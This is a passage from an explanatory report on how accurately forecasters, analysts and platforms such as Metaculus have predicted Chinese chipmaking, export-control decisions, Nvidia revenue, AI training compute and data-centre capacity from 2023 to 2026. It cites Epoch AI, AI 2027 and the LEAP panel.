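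Forecasters on a related Metaculus question gave a 70 per cent chance that a Chinese foundry would have a fifth of the world market before 2033. SMIC, China's leading foundry, had revenue of $8 billion in 2024, while TSMC had $122 billion in 2025. Even if these two companies were the whole market and it stopped growing, SMIC would have to more than triple its revenue to reach a fifth.

### Chinese lithography and Huawei's chips

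To expand, SMIC needs lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines can make chips as advanced as the 7-nanometre generation. More advanced chips need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these, and export controls keep them out of China.

In 2022 the RAND Forecasting Initiative's crowd gave a 3 per cent chance that the Chinese toolmaker SMEE would list a more advanced lithography machine, and SMEE did not list one. In *Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines* (2024), forecasters gave a 37 per cent chance that by the end of 2025 a Chinese organisation would produce immersion DUV machines that could process 140 wafers an hour, about half the speed of ASML's latest model. The platform never scored this question, but in September 2025 SMIC was still testing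 a less advanced Chinese machine whose maker planned mass production for 2027 at the earliest. If the answer was "no", the forecast's Brier score would be 0.14.

RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* compared crowd forecasting with an expert workshop. The workshop used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and revise their own. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary (2026), the two groups identified similar influences on China's progress, but the experts were slightly more accurate. The study covered forecasts for 2026 and 2030, but only the 2026 forecasts could have had outcomes when the summary was published.

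The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* uses ASML's history as a baseline. One estimate counts 30 years from the first DUV research tool in 1988 to TSMC's commercial 7-nanometre production in 2018. SMEE was founded in 2002, so the same interval puts China's equivalent milestone in 2032. Another matches China's best machine in 2025 to ASML's models of about 2007 and adds the 8 to 11 years that ASML and TSMC then needed, which gives 2033 to 2036. With other starting dates, the DUV forecasts extend to 2038 and the EUV forecasts run from 2037 to 2044.

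These dates are based only on ASML's experience. China could move faster because its engineers know which designs worked for ASML and can take apart its older machines, and its companies have hired some former ASML staff. But Chinese chipmakers have been reluctant to use domestic machines, which could slow progress because toolmakers need a working factory to find and fix faults. The analyst Dylan Patel predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. The AI Futures Project objects that "pre-commercial" would describe ASML's EUV machines throughout the 13 years from 2006 to 2019. It similarly criticizes a Metaculus question about a "fully functional" EUV machine, since a single prototype might be enough to resolve it "yes".

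SMIC's slow progress has favoured sceptical forecasters. Traders on Manifold gave it an 11 per cent chance of reaching the 3-nanometre generation before 2026. SMIC apparently still could not make 5-nanometre chips with an acceptable yield (the share of chips that work).

Forecasts of Huawei's output also depend on yield. Its 910C, the company's most capable AI chip of 2025, combined two pieces of silicon (dies) of about 665 square millimetres each. Epoch AI reports that Huawei reduced this to about 400 for the Ascend 950, probably because it expected to rely more on SMIC and less on dies from TSMC. If defects are spread evenly, the share of working dies is

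yield = e^(−defects per cm² × area in cm²).

With an assumed 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26 per cent of the larger dies and 45 per cent of the smaller ones would work. About 1.7 times as many of the smaller dies fit on a wafer, so a wafer of smaller dies would produce 2.8 times as many working dies. Someone could forecast SMIC's wafer production correctly and still be far off on the number of chips.

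In 2025 the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of that year to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They concluded that SMIC would no longer limit Huawei's production. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, because it lacks high-bandwidth memory. The two forecasts are compatible, since a memory shortage can limit Huawei's output however many dies SMIC makes. Asia Tech Feed, an industry newsletter, likewise predicts that Huawei will have more than 2.5 million dies in 2027, enough for 1.25 million chips at two dies each, but too little memory to use them all.

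Huawei's targets are hard to use as forecasts. IEEE ComSoc notes that Huawei's reported projections for 2025 and 2026 include dies already in stock and internal estimates of yield. Anyone writing a question on "production" would have to specify whether stockpiled dies from TSMC count.

Questions about chip quality are even harder to resolve. Manifold's *Will China develop domestic GPU with comparable performance to NVIDIA H100* needed only an official announcement from a Chinese company before the end of 2025 to resolve "yes". On 20 December the question's creator planned to resolve it "yes" because of an announcement by Huawei, but on 2 January it resolved "no". The Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate by researchers at DeepSeek that Huawei's 910C performs 60 per cent as well as the H100. Traders who knew that figure would still have had to guess how the creator would interpret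 "comparable".

### Decisions on export controls

In December 2023, Metaculus opened the *Chinese AI Chips* tournament to support research at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Erich Grunewald, a researcher there, wrote the questions, which extended to 2033. Participants could read a primer on the Chinese chip industry before forecasting.

Twenty-nine forecasters on a Metaculus question (2024) estimated the probability that a Chinese firm would place a large order for AI chips from the United States or its allies before 2027. Their community forecast was 31 per cent at one point and 50 per cent at the end, and the question resolved "yes". Their Baseline score over the life of the question was −11.3, slightly worse than a coin toss and about what a constant forecast of 46 per cent would have earned.

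Forecasters were far more certain about orders for domestic chips than for Nvidia's. Metaculus' *Will a Chinese firm make a large order of domestic AI chips* stood at 95 per cent and later at 99 per cent. The gap between the two forecasts probably exists because a Chinese company can order from Huawei without permission from Washington, whereas an order for Nvidia's chips depends on decisions in both Washington and Beijing.

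Licence decisions are hard to forecast because a few officials make them, often using private information, and can reverse them overnight. President Biden's executive order was revoked, for example, and Metaculus then annulled its question. Past decisions are also too few, and too different from one another, to give a reliable base rate. Nor can errors about a single ruling offset each other as they may in a forecast of sales to hundreds of customers, where one buyer may delay a purchase while another buys early.

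A shipment may also need several decisions in a row. Suppose the United States has a 70 per cent chance of granting a licence, the two sides then have a 70 per cent chance of agreeing on terms, and China then has a 70 per cent chance of letting its companies buy. Each step is likely, but the chance of a shipment is only 0.7³, or 34 per cent.

Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, shows why a question has to specify which step it covers, such as licensing or shipment. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia's revenue guidance for the quarter to July 2025 would have been $8 billion higher without US restrictions. By late August some Chinese customers had licences, but Nvidia had shipped nothing under them and had not finalised an agreement to give the US government 15 per cent of its H20 revenue from China. A question about licences would therefore have resolved "yes" while one about shipments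 was still at "no". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, valued the Chinese market at $50 billion, but Fortune reported that the company left China out of its forecast.

The debate then turned to the more powerful H200, which the Council on Foreign Relations considered far better for training than any other chip available in China. In February 2026 Nvidia still assumed no revenue from data-centre computing products in China in its outlook for the next quarter, which was a simple way to deal with decisions it could not predict.

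Other forecasts show that the best prediction is often that officials will do nothing. On will_aldred's question *Will the US restrict Chinese AI developers' access to US cloud compute* (2024), the Metaculus crowd's final probability was 1 per cent, and the US imposed no such restriction before 2025. The 64 per cent forecast of no new controls on five Chinese chipmakers in 2021 was also right. A forecaster who always predicts no change will do well on such questions but will miss the changes that matter most to chip supply.

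The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* shows that a crowd may be slow to conclude that new controls are unlikely. It asked about controls in 2025 on advanced AI chips, cloud access to computing or the files that contain a trained model. The consensus was 55 per cent on 9 May and 10 per cent on about 11 December, with three weeks left. If the answer was "no", the first forecast would have a Brier score of 0.30 and the second 0.01. Much of the improvement could have come simply because officials had less time left to act.

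### Nvidia's sales

Nvidia's revenue is easier to forecast a few weeks ahead. Customers order before the quarter begins, and Nvidia has to commit to buying wafers and memory long before it can deliver. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Nvidia's supply commitments had risen from $50.3 billion. When orders exceed what factories can make, the forecaster mainly has to estimate supply. In November 2025, Nvidia (2025) described its cloud GPUs as "sold out".

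Good Judgment Open has asked about Nvidia's quarterly revenue. Its forecasters divide their probability among ranges, usually $2 billion wide. In J-Z's question *What will be NVIDIA's total revenue in the third quarter* (2024), they gave only 4 per cent to the range of $35 billion to $37 billion, and revenue was $35.08 billion. If revenue had been $83 million lower, it would have fallen in a range to which they gave 36 per cent. The crowd's median forecast is less sensitive to such boundaries, and one can estimate it by assuming that the crowd spread its probability evenly within each range.

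The table compares Nvidia's reported revenue with these medians and, for later quarters, with the consensus of professional analysts. The extrapolation uses the previous quarter's growth rate. A minus sign means the forecast was too low.

| Quarter ending | Forecast | Revenue | Error of the forecast | Error of extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $32.7 billion (crowd) | $35.1 billion | −7% | −1.2% |
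| April 2025 | $44.4 billion (crowd) | $44.1 billion | +0.8% | +0.1% |
| July 2025 | $46.7 billion (crowd) | $46.7 billion | 0% | +5.6% |
| January 2026 | $66.2 billion (analysts) | $68.1 billion | −2.8% | +2.0% |
| April 2026 | $78.5 billion (analysts) | $81.6 billion | −3.8% | −0.2% |
| July 2026 | $92.2 billion (analysts) | $96.2 billion | −4.2% | +1.6% |

Extrapolation had the smaller error in five of the six quarters. The exception was the quarter to July 2025, when US restrictions reduced Nvidia's sales to China. Forecasters in *What will be NVIDIA's total revenue in the second quarter* (2025) started after the company had published its reduced guidance, so they could take the restrictions into account, which extrapolation did not. In the following quarter, which is not in the table, sales jumped to $57 billion. An extrapolation from the depressed growth rate would have been 13 per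 cent too low.

The crowd and the analysts had an easier task than these errors suggest, because each quarter was already over when they gave their last forecasts. No new policy could change the revenue by then, although nobody outside the company knew the exact figure. The poll for April 2025, *What will be NVIDIA's total revenue in the first quarter* (2025), closed on the day Nvidia announced its results. *Nvidia earnings preview* (Otto, 2026) recorded the analysts' consensus of $92.2 billion two days before the corresponding announcement.

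Analysts were too low in all three quarters, probably because they stayed close to Nvidia's cautious guidance. For the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia guided to about $65 billion, and S&P Global's *Nvidia post earnings review* (2026) put the consensus at $66.2 billion. For the next quarter, Nvidia guided to $78 billion, plus or minus 2 per cent, and analysts expected $78.5 billion. Actual revenue was 4.6 per cent above the midpoint, well outside that range. Companies have a reason to guide low, because falling short of investors' expectations usually does them more harm than exceeding them.

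Professional analysts were much less accurate over longer periods. According to Otto, in June 2025 they expected Nvidia's data-centre revenue to be $53.8 billion in the quarter to April 2026, and in May 2026 they expected $72.8 billion. The actual figure was $75.2 billion, so the later forecast was only 3 per cent too low, while the earlier one, made ten months before the quarter ended, was almost 30 per cent too low. Revenue had grown 73 per cent in the year to April 2025, and assuming the same growth for the next year would have given a forecast of $67.8 billion, which is 10 per cent too low.

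Nvidia could forecast further ahead than the analysts because it knew its orders. On its *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), it put visible revenue from its Blackwell and Rubin chips at $500 billion for 2025 and 2026 combined. Its total revenue from February 2025 to July 2026 was $394 billion, and its guidance of $108 billion for the next quarter would bring that to $502 billion with one quarter left. These totals include other products, but they suggest the $500 billion figure from November was about right or somewhat low.

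In August 2026 Nvidia gave its first year-ahead forecast (Gerut, 2026). It expected revenue to grow 70 per cent in the next fiscal year, although it said demand was growing 100 per cent. The gap suggests that Nvidia expects supply to limit its sales. If so, the forecast depends more on chip production than on demand, and a new export rule might only redirect chips to other buyers.

Nvidia's market value differs from the other forecasting targets because investors have already priced in the orders they know about. On Metaculus, 118 forecasters gave Nvidia a final chance of 0.1 per cent of having the world's largest market value at the end of 2024 (skmmcj, *Will Nvidia have the largest market cap in the world*, 2024), and it did not finish first. However, the question closed on 29 December, when only a very large move in share prices could have changed the answer. On another Metaculus question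 in 2025, the median forecast was that Nvidia would pass $10 trillion in October 2043, with a range from 2032 to 2048.

Forecasts for the whole chip industry cover many products besides AI chips. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics, an industry body that publishes sales forecasts twice a year, predicted in spring 2026 that worldwide sales would reach $1.51 trillion that year. The research company Gartner predicted about $1.3 trillion, and Asia Tech Feed expected $1.30 trillion to $1.45 trillion, with "high confidence". In TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, an analyst with almost 50 years of experience said the market was currently "extremely difficult" to forecast.

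Much of the uncertainty is about prices. Asia Tech Feed's *Semiconductors Outlook H2 2026–2027* forecasts 2026 price rises of 125 per cent for DRAM, computers' main working memory, and 234 per cent for NAND, the memory used for storage. When prices change this fast, a forecaster who knew exactly how many chips factories would make could still misjudge the industry's revenue by hundreds of billions of dollars.

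## Expert forecasts of compute and data centre capacity, 2024 to 2026

Specialists who forecast without a crowd usually break a quantity into parts, estimate each part from industry data, company plans or past growth, and multiply the results. Readers who disagree with an estimate can replace it and recalculate, which they cannot do with a community prediction. But errors in the parts multiply, and an analyst may overlook a part. Analysts often run a Monte Carlo simulation to get a range as well as a central figure. A computer repeatedly draws a random value for each part from its plausible range and combines the values.

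### Whether training can keep growing until 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI used this approach to study whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year. On that trend, the largest run would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, about 10,000 times the estimate for GPT-4. For each of four possible limits, the researchers estimated the supply in 2030 and the largest run it would allow, assuming a run lasts two to nine months.

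| Limit | Supply for training in 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency (unavoidable delays) | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first, followed by chips. Its estimate of the power needed starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needed 1,700 watts, including its share of networking and cooling, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times as large. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, lower numerical precision to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Power would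 then have to grow only

5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 200-fold, to about 6 GW.

US data centres had a capacity of about 40 GW. At 15 per cent growth a year, they would reach 90 GW by 2030, and uses other than AI would need 60 GW of that. The best-supplied company might control a third of the remaining 30 GW and put 80 per cent of its share into one training run, which would give that run 8 GW.

This margin is thin and depends heavily on the assumed growth rate, because AI gets only the power that other uses leave over. About 11 GW would be left for AI at 10 per cent growth, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, and about 133 GW at 30 per cent, the top. The margin also depends on the 80 per cent share. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* reports that AI's power demand is split about equally between training, experiments and inference (the running of finished models). A company that could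 spare only a third of its power for one run would have 3.3 GW, little more than half of what the run needs.

Later estimates of the power needed are similar or higher. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* quotes an Epoch AI projection from April 2025 that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 will need 9 GW, 2 million chips and $200 billion. A paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, gives 4 to 16 GW for the largest runs of 2030, according to Longterm Wiki.

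Supply forecasts have also risen. In *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026), BloombergNEF forecasts that US capacity will be 118 GW in 2030, 52 per cent more than it forecast in December 2025. If other uses still took 60 GW, AI would have 58 GW, almost twice Epoch AI's central estimate.

Epoch AI expected advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory to be the bottlenecks in chip production. TSMC was expanding its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month to about 34,000 during 2024, and planned to increase it by 60 per cent a year through 2026. Epoch AI projected from such plans that the number of processor dies for AI would grow by 30 to 100 per cent a year. If chip performance also kept improving 1.35-fold a year, the total computing power produced would grow 1.8- to 2.7-fold a year. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power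 of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, near the top of that range.

Epoch AI estimated that the web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, while the largest known training sets in 2024 had about 15 trillion. With 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla, a developer who trained on all of this text would have a model of 25 trillion parameters. Its training compute would be

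6 × (2.5 × 10¹³) × (5 × 10¹⁴) = 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP,

which is below the trend for 2030. Epoch AI therefore counted images and video as well. At 22 tokens for each image or second of video, they add roughly 400 trillion tokens. It left out synthetic data because the evidence for its usefulness was mixed.

Latency limits how much a developer can speed up a training run by adding chips. A model processes its training data in batches, one after another, and each batch has to pass through the model's layers in order. Epoch AI assumed that a batch's two passes through each layer take at least 0.12 milliseconds in total. With batches of 60 million tokens and a limit of nine months, the largest possible model would have 700 trillion parameters and process about ten batches a second. Its training would take 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, 300 times the trend for 2030, so latency is unlikely to limit training this decade.

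The largest known training run, GPT-6 Astra, used an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, below the 2.6 × 10²⁷ that the trend of fourfold annual growth from GPT-4 would have given by September 2026. The record would have to grow 3.5-fold a year from now on to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030, or fivefold a year to reach it by the start of 2030. Epoch AI claimed that such a run would be feasible but did not predict that anyone would pay for one, so a smaller record in 2030 would not prove the claim wrong.

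The growth of individual data centres makes a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP look more plausible. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, when xAI opened Colossus with about 100,000 H100s. The run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, which a single site would have in early 2029 if growth continued at that rate.

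Epoch AI has published arguments for and against such growth continuing. Its *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that xAI built Colossus, which draws about 300 MW, in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion site, at over 1.5 GW, will take four to five years. A company that has to commit money four years ahead cannot wait to see whether its next model makes money. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* nevertheless concludes that compute, investment and energy use will probably keep growing exponentially until 2030. It lists a change in investors' mood, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

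### How many models will pass a threshold

In May 2025 Epoch AI forecast how many notable models would exceed a given amount of training compute. Its method first projects the largest run of each year by multiplying the investment in hardware, the computing speed that a dollar buys and the length of the run. For 2030 the median investment is $200 billion. An H100 with its servers and networking cost roughly $36,000 in 2023, so that sum would have bought 5.6 million of them. If each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, price-performance improves 5.5-fold by 2030 and the run lasts six months (1.6 × 10⁷ seconds), the total is

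5.6 × 10⁶ × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 5.5 × 1.6 × 10⁷ ≈ 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP,

the same as in the 2024 study.

Epoch AI then assigned the year's other models less compute than the largest one, in the proportions seen since 2010, and counted the models above each threshold. Its scenarios differ in three inputs: investment in the largest run, the number of notable models published each year, and how many of them use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute.

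| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in the largest run, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models published in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models above a tenth of the largest run, 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The number of models close to the largest run strongly affects the early counts but has little effect by 2030, when 10²⁶ FLOP will be an ordinary amount and the total number of models will matter more. For two of these inputs, the average forecasts of Epoch AI's own staff roughly matched the chosen paths.

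The first version of the scenarios required an implausible amount of electricity, so Epoch AI cut the median investment from $300 billion to $200 billion and the aggressive one from $2 trillion to $1 trillion. Even after these cuts, training in the aggressive scenario would need 700 GW in 2030, about seven times the typical forecast of power demand for all AI. Epoch AI called this plausible but unlikely.

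Financial analysts' forecasts suggest that the median scenario is affordable. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows capital spending by hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centres, at $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and an estimated $777 billion in 2026. Analysts expect about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then little growth, to $1.2 trillion in 2030. A $200 billion cluster would take a sixth of 2030 spending, and a $1 trillion cluster would take most of it. The analysts may be too cautious about later years, as they were about Nvidia's sales.

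The forecast of 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP reaches its deadline in a few weeks, but it will be hard to check because it covers only models with a compute estimate, and many of the newest leading models have none. The median scenario also put the first model above 10²⁷ FLOP about a year after the first above 10²⁶, which was Grok 3 in February 2025. That was too early, at least on public estimates, since Astra's is still just below 10²⁷. The first model above 10²⁸ FLOP is forecast for 2027 in the aggressive scenario, 2028 in the median one and 2029 in the conservative one, so it is too soon to judge those forecasts. Growth of 2.8-fold a year from Astra's estimate would reach 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2028.

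### The compute forecast behind "AI 2027"

"AI 2027", published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI research becomes almost fully automated during 2027. Romeo Dean, who wrote its compute forecast, expected chips to improve 1.35-fold a year and manufacturers to make 1.65 times as many each year, with packaging and memory as the bottlenecks. Together, these rates give growth of about 2.2-fold a year. The world's stock of AI computing power would rise from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Dean also expected the leading company's share of that stock to grow about 1.5-fold a year, so its compute would grow 3.4-fold a year.

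Dean described the forecasts of production and ownership as uncertain but informed. He called the forecast of how a company would divide its compute between training, experiments and customers only "a best guess". The sizes of future training runs depend on all three.

| Quantity | Forecast | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 18 million | at most about 13–20 million |
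| Annual growth of the stock | 2.25-fold | 2.6-fold in the latest year |
| Spending on AI data centres, 2025 | $400 billion | $416 billion by hyperscalers, for all purposes |
| Spending on AI data centres, 2026 | $600 billion | about $800 billion by US hyperscalers, for all purposes |
| Leading company's compute costs, 2026 | $30–40 billion | about $36 billion (Anthropic) |
| Largest run completed by February 2026 (FLOP) | 4 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) |

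The evidence on the world's stock of AI compute is indirect. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts their share of the world total that year at 20 to 30 per cent, which implies a total of at most 13 to 20 million, depending on the share.

That share also suggests that compute has become concentrated faster than Dean expected. Dean estimated that the three companies used 11 per cent of the stock at the end of 2024 and projected that leading companies' shares would roughly triple in three years. At a constant growth rate, the three would have had about 16 per cent at the end of 2025.

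The spending forecast for 2026 was probably too low. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) gives the analysts' consensus of $800 billion for US hyperscalers but describes this figure as an imperfect measure because it includes some spending unrelated to AI and leaves out private companies and firms outside the United States.

The figure for Anthropic comes from Epoch AI's estimate that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 and that this spending was growing fourfold a year. At that pace, spending for all of 2026 comes to about $36 billion.

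Dean's worst error was the projection for the largest training run, which was eight times as high as the largest known run at the time and is still more than four times as high as the estimate for Astra. In the forecast, the leading run grows fourfold in the nine months to February 2026. The largest known run grew 1.9-fold in the 14 months from Grok 4 to Astra, less than a third of that pace on a logarithmic scale. Companies got roughly as much compute as Dean expected but used less of it than expected for any single run.

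Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, came to a similar conclusion about their own scenario. They found that real progress was about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario across all quantitative predictions. Compute was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. Their best guess was that nobody had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, though they called their uncertainty "extremely wide".

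Seven of the 15 predictions that Lifland and Kokotajlo graded were about compute. The average score rose to 75 per cent when they gave every prediction equal weight, so the compute forecasts evidently did better than most of the others. They preferred to weight each subject equally because they consider compute less central to the pace of AI progress.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the overall score to between 70 and 90 per cent. The increase is not evidence that the compute forecasts had improved, because the new grading excludes those for late 2025. It also excludes the compute budget of the largest Chinese company, for lack of data.

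It is too early to judge the forecast of 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. If the stock was 13 to 20 million at the end of 2025 and keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, it will be 90 to 135 million by then. Metaculus' *What will be the total AI compute capacity on January 1, 2028?* (2025) has a lower estimate of 64.8 million, which would require growth to slow to about twofold a year. Only three people have forecast on that question, so the estimate is weak evidence of what a larger group would expect.

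### The LEAP panel and the capacity of large data centres

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, takes a different approach in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), asking many specialists the same questions every month and publishing the median answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The monthly rounds, or waves, began in June 2025 and will run for three years. Participants explain their forecasts in writing, so the institute can later compare the reasoning of accurate and inaccurate forecasters.

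This group is much larger than the 14 to 21 experts who answered each compute question in 2022. Early waves covered demand for compute only indirectly, for example by asking what share of US electricity AI would use in 2030. The median expert expected 7 per cent.

Wave 4 ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025 and asked about hyperscale data centres, defined as those with a capacity of at least 100 megawatts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated their worldwide capacity at 36 GW in 2024 and projected 62 to 108 GW for the end of 2030. The experts' median of 92 GW implies annual growth of

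(92 ÷ 36)^(1/6) − 1 ≈ 16.9 per cent.

| Forecast for the end of 2030 | Capacity | Multiple of 2024 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, low | 62 GW | 1.7 | 9.5% |
| Public | 83 GW | 2.3 | 14.9% |
| Superforecasters | 86 GW | 2.4 | 15.6% |
| Experts | 92 GW | 2.6 | 16.9% |
| IEA, high | 108 GW | 3.0 | 20.1% |

The difference between experts and superforecasters was not statistically significant. All three medians are within 7 GW of 85 GW, the middle of the IEA's range, so many participants may have started from the IEA's projection. Their written reasons differed more than their forecasts. Some thought the rush to build data centres was a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in enough revenue to justify it.

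The medians are hard to reconcile with the current growth of AI computing power, which rose 2.6-fold in the latest year. Chips' computation per watt has historically improved about 1.28-fold a year, which implies that AI's electricity capacity doubles every year. Epoch AI cites an estimate of 11 GW for AI data centres worldwide in 2024, which would become 88 GW by the end of 2027 at that rate. AI alone would then need almost as much capacity as the experts expected all hyperscale data centres to have three years later. Either growth will slow sharply, perhaps because grid connections and construction take so long, or the panel's forecasts are too low.

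Industry forecasts made since then suggest the panel's forecast was too low. BloombergNEF's figure for the United States was about 78 GW in December 2025, while Wave 4 was under way, and 118 GW seven months later. The later figure includes smaller data centres, but Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* (2026) projects that hyperscale companies will have two-thirds of the world's capacity by 2031. If the same share applied to the United States in 2030, the country would have 79 GW of hyperscale capacity, leaving only 13 GW of the experts' 92 GW for the rest of the world.

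The panel's experts also underestimated AI capabilities. In the same wave, their median forecast was that the best model would solve 33 per cent of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. This is stronger evidence that they underestimate software progress than that they underestimate data centre growth, which depends on land, power and permits.

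Other analysts measure capacity differently, so their figures are hard to compare with LEAP's. ABI Research's *Hyperscaler Data Center Capacity to Surge More Than 6x by 2035* counts only the power that reaches the computing equipment. Its baseline is 24.4 GW in 2025, well below the IEA's figure for 2024, and it forecasts 147 GW in 2035. That is growth of almost 20 per cent a year, faster than LEAP's experts expect, but at that rate capacity would reach only about 60 GW in 2030. JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026) includes data centres of every size and forecasts that their capacity will grow 14 per cent a year, doubling to about 200 GW by 2030.

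LEAP's more recent waves have covered other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* summarises Wave 8, which was about when AI will match human abilities and how it will affect society. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on Wave 9, which was about catastrophic risks. The capacity question also covered the ends of 2026 and 2027, so the panel's first data centre forecasts are due to resolve after the end of this month.

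## Studies of platform accuracy on AI questions, 2023 to 2026

By 2023 enough of Metaculus's AI questions had resolved to score the platform as a whole. In an analysis that March, the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.237 in one AI category, barely better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50 per cent. In May Metaculus (2023) replied with *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, which covers a larger set of 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones.

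On the yes-or-no questions, the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.207 and the platform's accuracy-weighted aggregate had a score of 0.182. Metaculus argued that 0.207 is far from chance. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives an event a probability of p can expect a score of p(1 − p), which is 0.207 when p is about 29 or 71 per cent. Even an ideal forecaster therefore does no better if the questions are hard. Metaculus also simulated the outcomes as if its average forecasts were the true probabilities, and almost a quarter of the simulations gave a score worse than 0.207.

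This is consistent with the forecasts being well calibrated, but it does not show that they contained much information. If 29 per cent of questions resolve "yes", someone who answers 29 per cent every time also scores about 0.21. Grilo (2023) tested a baseline of this kind in *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors*. If s of the n earlier questions in a category resolved "yes", the baseline gives the next one a probability of (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

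| Brier score | AI questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline from past frequencies | 0.248 | 0.247 |
| Community prediction | 0.210 | 0.127 |
| Accuracy-weighted aggregate | 0.160 | 0.122 |

The community prediction improved on the baseline by 49 per cent across all questions but by only 15 per cent on AI questions. The weighted aggregate improved on the baseline by 35 per cent on AI questions, so a few forecasters with good records apparently knew much more about AI than the median participant.

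This advantage disappeared on numerical questions, the form Metaculus uses for its main questions on training compute. Metaculus scored these with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which treats a forecast curve as a set of yes-or-no forecasts, one for every threshold on the question's scale, and averages their Brier scores. The community prediction scored 0.096, the weighted aggregate 0.103 and a flat curve over the whole scale 0.172. A Metaculus researcher explained that the community had been overconfident on the worst-scoring questions. The weighted aggregate made this overconfidence worse by pushing forecasts further towards the extremes.

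A flat curve is an easy baseline to beat when the quantity being forecast has a clear trend. Metaculus also grouped questions on hardware and export bans with questions on company strategy, AI laws and other subjects, so its averages are weak evidence of its accuracy on compute.

Prieto's study of the 2020 tournament, which treats compute separately, found that forecasters overestimated compute and underestimated benchmarks, and that the difference was statistically significant. When a forecast was too optimistic, the true value was more likely to be below the forecast's 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th, so many of the ranges were too narrow. Forecasts two years ahead were no less accurate than those made less than a year ahead, and forecasts on questions with 100 forecasters were no more accurate than those on questions with 25. Prieto was about 80 per cent confident that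 the crowd had really underestimated benchmarks, but thought the evidence of bias on compute was much weaker because of the GPU price spike.

### Calibration of the markets

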